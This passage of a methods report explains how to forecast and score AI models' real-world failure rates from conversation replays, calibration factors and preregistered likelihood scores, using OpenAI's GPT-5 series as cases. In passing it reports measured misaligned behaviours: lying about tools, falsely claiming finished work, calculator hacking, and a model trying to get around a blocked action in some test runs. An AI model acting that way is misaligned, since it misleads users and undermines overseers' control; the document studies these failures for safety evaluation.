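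The correction works much less well elsewhere. In the table below, "past errors" means this correction, calculated separately for each category from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The last column uses a different correction, explained after the table. All rates are failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Observed | Raw replay | Corrected by past errors | Corrected by old model's replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
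| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 68.3 | 54.4 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 127.4 | 81.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
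| Typical error | | 1.48x | 1.62x | 1.39x |

Correcting by past errors helps in only four of the nine categories and makes the typical error larger. It adds the most error in the violent wrongdoing category, where it more than doubles a forecast that was exactly right. The GPT-5.2 forecast in that category had been 4.0x too low, and the correction treats this as a lasting bias.

The alternative in the last column measures the bias of the replay on the old model. Before GPT-5.4's release, the developer already knows GPT-5.2's real failure rate and can have GPT-5.2 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The correction is

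d_new = new model's replay rate × (old model's real rate / old model's replay rate)

For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 and its replay rate was 37.6. GPT-5.4's replay rate was 36.5, so its forecast is 36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6, or 54.4. This calculation uses the earlier relative-change formula, with the replay in place of Challenging Prompts. It removes any environment error that affects both models equally, but doesn't correct for changes in the conversations.

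This correction also reduces the typical error for GPT-5.2, from 2.1x to 1.9x. For GPT-5.1, it makes almost no difference across eight of the categories taken together, but it makes the estimate for extremism far worse, because GPT-5's real rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is too small to scale reliably. A developer should leave such rare categories uncorrected.

### When a correction is justified

Let μ be the average logarithm of c over many releases and σ its standard deviation. On the logarithmic scale, the raw forecast has an expected squared error of μ² + σ². Estimating the correction from n past releases removes μ² but adds σ²/n, because the estimate is itself uncertain. Correcting is therefore worthwhile when

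|μ| > σ / √n

In other words, the bias must be large compared with the uncertainty about it. When the developer estimates μ and σ from only two releases, this means checking whether both errors were in the same direction. Harassment, violence and violent wrongdoing pass that check, but the correction would have helped only harassment. Two releases are too few to choose categories this way.

Even harassment is a less convincing case than its three similar errors suggest. As the breakdown above shows, the environment error fell from 2.06x to 1.49x between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the effect of the conversations happened to change by about as much in the opposite direction. Such changes may not offset each other in future releases.

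Pooling the categories gives a more cautious correction. Averaged over all nine, the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were about 1.37x too low. Raising every GPT-5.4 forecast by that factor improves six of the nine and reduces the typical error from 1.48x to 1.41x. The gain is small, but a single bad forecast can't distort a shared correction much.

Some gaps between the replayed and real failure rates are small enough to be sampling noise and don't need correcting. If the true rates are the same and the failure counts are a and b, the measured rates will differ by less than a factor of exp(1.645 × √(1/a + 1/b)) about 90% of the time. That factor is 2.1 with ten failures in each sample and 1.3 with 100. A 1.5x gap may therefore be noise in a rare category but a real bias in a common one.

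OpenAI ran a check like this in July 2026 by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories and consistent with noise. For misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, the median was 1.5x, and several errors were too large for chance to explain, so a correction is worth trying in those categories.

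Correcting a new forecast using past ones also requires the replay method to stay the same, but OpenAI has changed its method repeatedly. The team made the replay more realistic between March and April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its outcomes. The smoothed rates also indicate that the final GPT-5.4 forecasts used a different number of replies from the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts, so the three harassment errors may come from different methods. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI still called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI had made further changes by July, so multiplying its harassment forecast for Sol by the old factor of 1.87 would be unjustified.

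After such a change, the developer can rerun the new method on the conversations it used for past forecasts, if it has kept them and the old models. Otherwise, the correction based on the old model's replay is better, because both replays use the current method. OpenAI similarly compares replays of Sol and GPT-5.5 to predict the change between them. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful mental health replies. These predictions are tentative because OpenAI used a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

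### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent private traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

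A larger comparison found a wider range of errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories. About 11x in either direction was the range needed to cover 95% of the forecasts, and their correlation with real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. However, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking in WildChat conversations about as often as in deployment, even though the conversations were written years before the behaviour existed.

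WildChat is much less reliable for failures linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme errors probably account for much of this gap, because they report an average error of only 3.6x across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

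Graders use a model's private reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, but outsiders usually can't see that reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6x to 4.0x and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

An outside group can calibrate its WildChat forecasts the same way a developer does, but only if the developer publishes deployment failure rates for its past models. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies. Their ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations. But without the other companies' deployment failure rates, the replay can rank their models but can't give a calibrated forecast of how often they fail in use.

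### What a replay can miss

A replay normally covers only one new reply, so it can't show how a user reacts to the new model over an hour, or how the model gradually drifts into a failure it wouldn't produce immediately. This may have contributed to the error for emotional reliance, which often develops over many messages. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary. The gap between GPT-5.1's and GPT-5.2's conversations suggests that earlier replies can matter.

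Replaying old conversations, however many, also cannot test tools or abilities that the old model lacked. The developer needs new tests or a small staged release for those.

A larger sample can reveal rarer failures, but the size needed can be impractical. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

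A developer could sample more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and then weight the results to correct for this. If risky conversations make up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, each failure among them counts for one-fiftieth as much as it would in an ordinary random sample. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It would give a much better estimate of rare failures in conversations that someone already considers risky, but it would leave fewer ordinary conversations in which to find other failures.

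## Scoring the forecast after release

Within weeks of a release, the developer can measure the new model's deployment failure rates and compare them with the forecast rates. This comparison proves little if the developer chooses the method after seeing the results. With 20 categories, several possible graders and a choice of weeks to count, some combination will usually make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

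### What to fix in advance

Preregistration guards against fitting the forecasts or the analysis to the outcomes. The forecaster deposits the forecasts and the planned analysis, with a date, before looking at the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used the Open Science Framework, a public registry, to register a forecast for each of the 20 categories, the measurement window, two rival forecasts, a scoring rule and the statistical tests. Their method also keeps the grader's instructions for each category fixed, so that the same grader labels the replies before and after release.

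The researchers registered three hypotheses. The first two were that deployment simulation, which replays recent conversations through the new model, would beat the no-change forecast and that it would beat the line fitted to Challenging Prompts results. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above the rate their audit could detect. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations later found none.

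The window ran from 7 to 21 days after release, or 12 to 26 March 2026. Failure rates vary from week to week, so fixing the window in advance prevents a developer from picking a favourable fortnight. Skipping the first week presumably excludes some of the people who are only trying out the new model.

Even a two-week window can be too long if the model changes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, has two October 2026 updates for GPT-6 Luna, a small model released in September. A registration should name the exact model version and state what happens if the developer replaces it during the window.

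Williams and colleagues describe single-number forecasts, without prediction intervals. A developer should register an interval along with the number, because a 3x miss is within a stated range of 5x either way but outside a range of 1.5x. The forecast must also be for the system that users will get. If an alarming forecast leads the developer to retrain the model or add a filter, the developer needs to make a new forecast. Otherwise a successful repair will look like a forecasting error.

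### The likelihood score

The registered scoring rule was the binomial negative log-likelihood. It measures how improbable the observed number of failures was under the forecast, and lower scores are better. If graders find K failures in N turns, a forecast rate of p scores

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

Suppose the graders find 20 failures in 100,000 turns. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, p is 0.0001 and log p is −9.21. The 20 failures contribute 20 × 9.21, or 184.2, and the other 99,980 turns contribute 10.0, for a total of 194.2. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 scores 190.3, and a forecast of 40 scores 196.5.

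The forecasts of 10 and 40 are both wrong by 2x, but the high one costs more: 6.1 points above the perfect score, compared with 3.9 for the low one. For rare failures, the penalty is very nearly

penalty = K × (r − 1 − log r)

where r is the forecast divided by the observed rate. The bracket is 0.19 when the forecast is half the observed rate and 0.31 when it is double. A developer worried about releasing a model that is worse than expected would want the opposite, so it should report the direction of each error alongside the score.

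This is a proper scoring rule, because forecasters get the best score on average by stating the rate they expect, meaning the mean of the possible rates. Under multiplicative error, averaged on the logarithmic scale, they score best by stating the median instead. With the pooled spread calculated earlier, the mean is about 1.3 times the median, so a forecaster needs to know the scoring rule before deciding which number to register.

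### When the two measures disagree

The penalty is proportional to the number of failures, so common failures dominate the average. The replay's forecast was 3.5x too low for extremism and 2.5x too low for fabricated facts. The penalty for fabricated facts was about 40 times as large, because that failure was 70 times as common.

This can change which method looks best. The next table shows both measures for the five formulas tried earlier on GPT-5.4. The penalty is the forecast's score minus a perfect forecast's score, per 100,000 turns, summed over the seven categories in which every model had at least one test failure.

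| Forecast | Typical error | Likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Partial adjustment (exponent 0.23) | 1.25x | 9 |
| No change | 1.45x | 16 |
| Fitted line | 1.55x | 37 |
| Relative change | 1.66x | 22 |
| Constant factor | 1.67x | 25 |

The fitted line ranks third by typical error and last by likelihood. Its forecast for sexual content, the most common of the seven failures, accounts for about 60% of its penalty.

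Giving common failures more weight makes sense if every failure is equally bad, but less so when the categories range from invented facts to sexual content involving minors. In the comparison between the replay and the no-change forecast, the category for minors accounted for about 0.1% of the total difference in scores, counting differences in both directions, so a forecast could be badly wrong in that category without visibly affecting the result. Publishing the score for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

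### How the replay did against its rivals

To compare two forecasts, Williams and colleagues subtracted the rival's score from the replay's score in each category and averaged the differences. They then used a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test recalculates the average for every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences, and the p-value is the share of these averages that favour the replay at least as much as the observed average does.

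The overall result is best read as a tie between the replay and the no-change forecast. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three categories account for about 80% of the total difference. The replay did much worse on fabricated facts (by 100 points per 100,000 turns) and calculator hacking (by 57), and much better on lying about tools (by 97). Its typical multiplicative error was marginally smaller, at about 1.75x compared with 1.80x for the no-change forecast.

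The team points out that the replay beat the no-change forecast more often in categories whose rates changed more. It had the smaller multiplicative error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5x, and in three of the other nine. This pattern is encouraging but partly automatic, since the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5x in every category of the first group. Forecasters also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

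The replay scored better than the fitted line in six of nine categories. The p-value is 0.047, because 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations of the nine differences favour the replay at least as much as the observed one. Nearly all of the replay's net advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism, the categories where the line had a reversed slope or had to use a test failure rate of zero. Without the two zero-rate categories, the p-value rises to 0.19. The result is stronger evidence that a line fitted to three points can be badly wrong than that the replay is accurate.

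### How the registration changed

The team registered its forecasts twice and corrected the analysis afterwards. The table gives the average score difference per 100,000 turns at each stage. A negative number means the replay did better.

| Stage | Against no change | p-value | Against fitted line | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.135 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
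| After corrections | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say they registered the March forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, although the window opened on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies the model came out on 5 March. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, leaving the categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests unchanged. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

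During the analysis they found two mistakes that had both favoured the replay. They had miscalculated the fitted line's forecasts, and fixing this reduced the replay's average advantage over the line by a third. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. This error accounts for the whole shift from −7.8 to +3.2 in the replay's comparison with the no-change forecast.

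The p-value of 0.006 should be disregarded because it comes from a comparison with a rival method that the team had accidentally weakened. The corrected p-value is 0.047, but the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes and says the result should not count as confirmatory. The team did report corrections that made its own method look worse, which is somewhat reassuring.

By 20 April, people had been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks, so OpenAI's records already contained the outcomes. Outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at them before the change from 0.135 to 0.006. Forecasts registered before release don't require that trust, because the outcomes don't yet exist.

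The p-values are also unstable. The replay's average advantage over the line was almost the same in the first and last rows, 5.8 and 6.1, but one p-value is 0.135 and the other 0.047. With nine categories, the p-value depends heavily on how the advantage is spread among them, so these two results should not be treated as a failure and a success. The test also assumes that the differences are independent, but failure rates in different categories tend to move together, so the evidence is probably weaker than either p-value suggests. Above all, the test covers a single release, and even twenty categories would not make up for the lack of a second model.

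A developer can avoid some of this trouble if, before registering anything, it runs the complete scoring program on an earlier release whose outcomes it already knows and has a second person recalculate the rival forecasts from the original tables. The trial run might have exposed the error in the fitted line, and the recalculation would have caught the wrong rate for fabricated facts.

### Adding the new release to the record

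Once the outcomes are known, the developer adds the new release's calibration factors to the record, which changes both the central estimate and the range. With GPT-5.4 included, the average factor for violence falls only slightly, from 0.00094 to 0.00090, and the 95% range for the next release narrows from 3.5x to 2.2x in either direction. For self-harm, where GPT-5.4's rate fell outside the earlier range, the range widens from 2.7x to 7.5x.

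The developer should keep the original forecast on record even if it later rescores the old models. Replacing that forecast with one recalculated from better data makes the method look more reliable than it was.

The next step is to check how often the ranges contained the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, the ranges based on each category's own history contained six of the seven observed rates, and the pooled ranges contained all seven. This test is weak because, if each pooled "95%" range had only an 80% chance of containing its outcome, all seven would still do so about one time in five. Ruling out coverage below 90% would take 29 successes in a row, even if the outcomes were independent. A range can also contain the outcome just because it is very wide, as happened for hate.

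Measuring how far each outcome fell from its forecast uses more of the information:

z = (log observed rate − log forecast) / standard deviation of the log forecast error

If the forecasts are unbiased and the ranges have the right width, z should average about 0 over many forecasts, and its square about 1. For the seven constant-factor forecasts for GPT-5.4, using the pooled spread, z averages 0.4 and its square 0.7. So the forecasts were a little low and the ranges a little wide, but both differences could easily be due to chance. If z stayed positive over several releases, that would show that the forecasts are systematically too low, long before many outcomes fell outside their ranges.

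When an outcome falls outside its range, the developer should first look for a change in measurement, such as a new grader, and then check whether a handful of test failures could explain the miss. GPT-5.4's self-harm factor, for example, came from a test failure rate of 1.3%, which may represent only a few prompts. The developer should conclude that the true factor has moved only after ruling out both explanations.

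A forecast can fall within its range and still be worse than assuming no change, so the developer should set a separate rule in advance for whether to keep using the factor. For example, the factor could become the main forecast only after it beats the no-change forecast over several releases combined. It would not qualify on OpenAI's data, because the average factor did worse than the no-change forecast for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For the next model, it would be sensible to use the no-change forecast and register the partial adjustment as an alternative, which would be the first fair test of that adjustment.

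### What system cards should report

When OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, it could not fairly compare its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed its replay method too much. It promises to make such checks a priority in future cards. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old measurement procedure once more on the released model's conversations, even after building a better one.

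OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 shows why it is worth comparing forecasts with results from real users. On a test with simulated users, the new ChatGPT version of Sol failed on 9.9% of its replies about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. A forecast that scaled the deployment rate by the same ratio would have predicted that it would triple. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and says it will investigate the discrepancy. It gives no rates from the online trial, so outsiders can't calculate how wrong the forecast would have been.

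The safety and alignment sections of the September card for GPT-6 Astra forecast failures only in OpenAI's internal coding work, not in ChatGPT. They also don't compare July's forecasts for Sol with Sol's later record. The card shows how quickly a published test rate can go out of date. OpenAI first reported that Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, after slightly updating its tests, it reported 7.3% for the same model.

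Outsiders could repeat the whole calculation if each system card included:

- the number of test items and failures in each category, for the new model and its predecessors, all scored with the same version of the test and grader
- the number of deployment failures, turns, conversations and users in each category, with the dates and any excluded traffic
- the exact model versions, and whether the counts come before or after filtering
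- the grader's estimated rates of missed failures and false flags, on the test and in deployment
- the new model's forecasts and ranges, the date of registration, and the rival forecasts
- the previous model's forecasts beside its observed rates, with every later correction marked.
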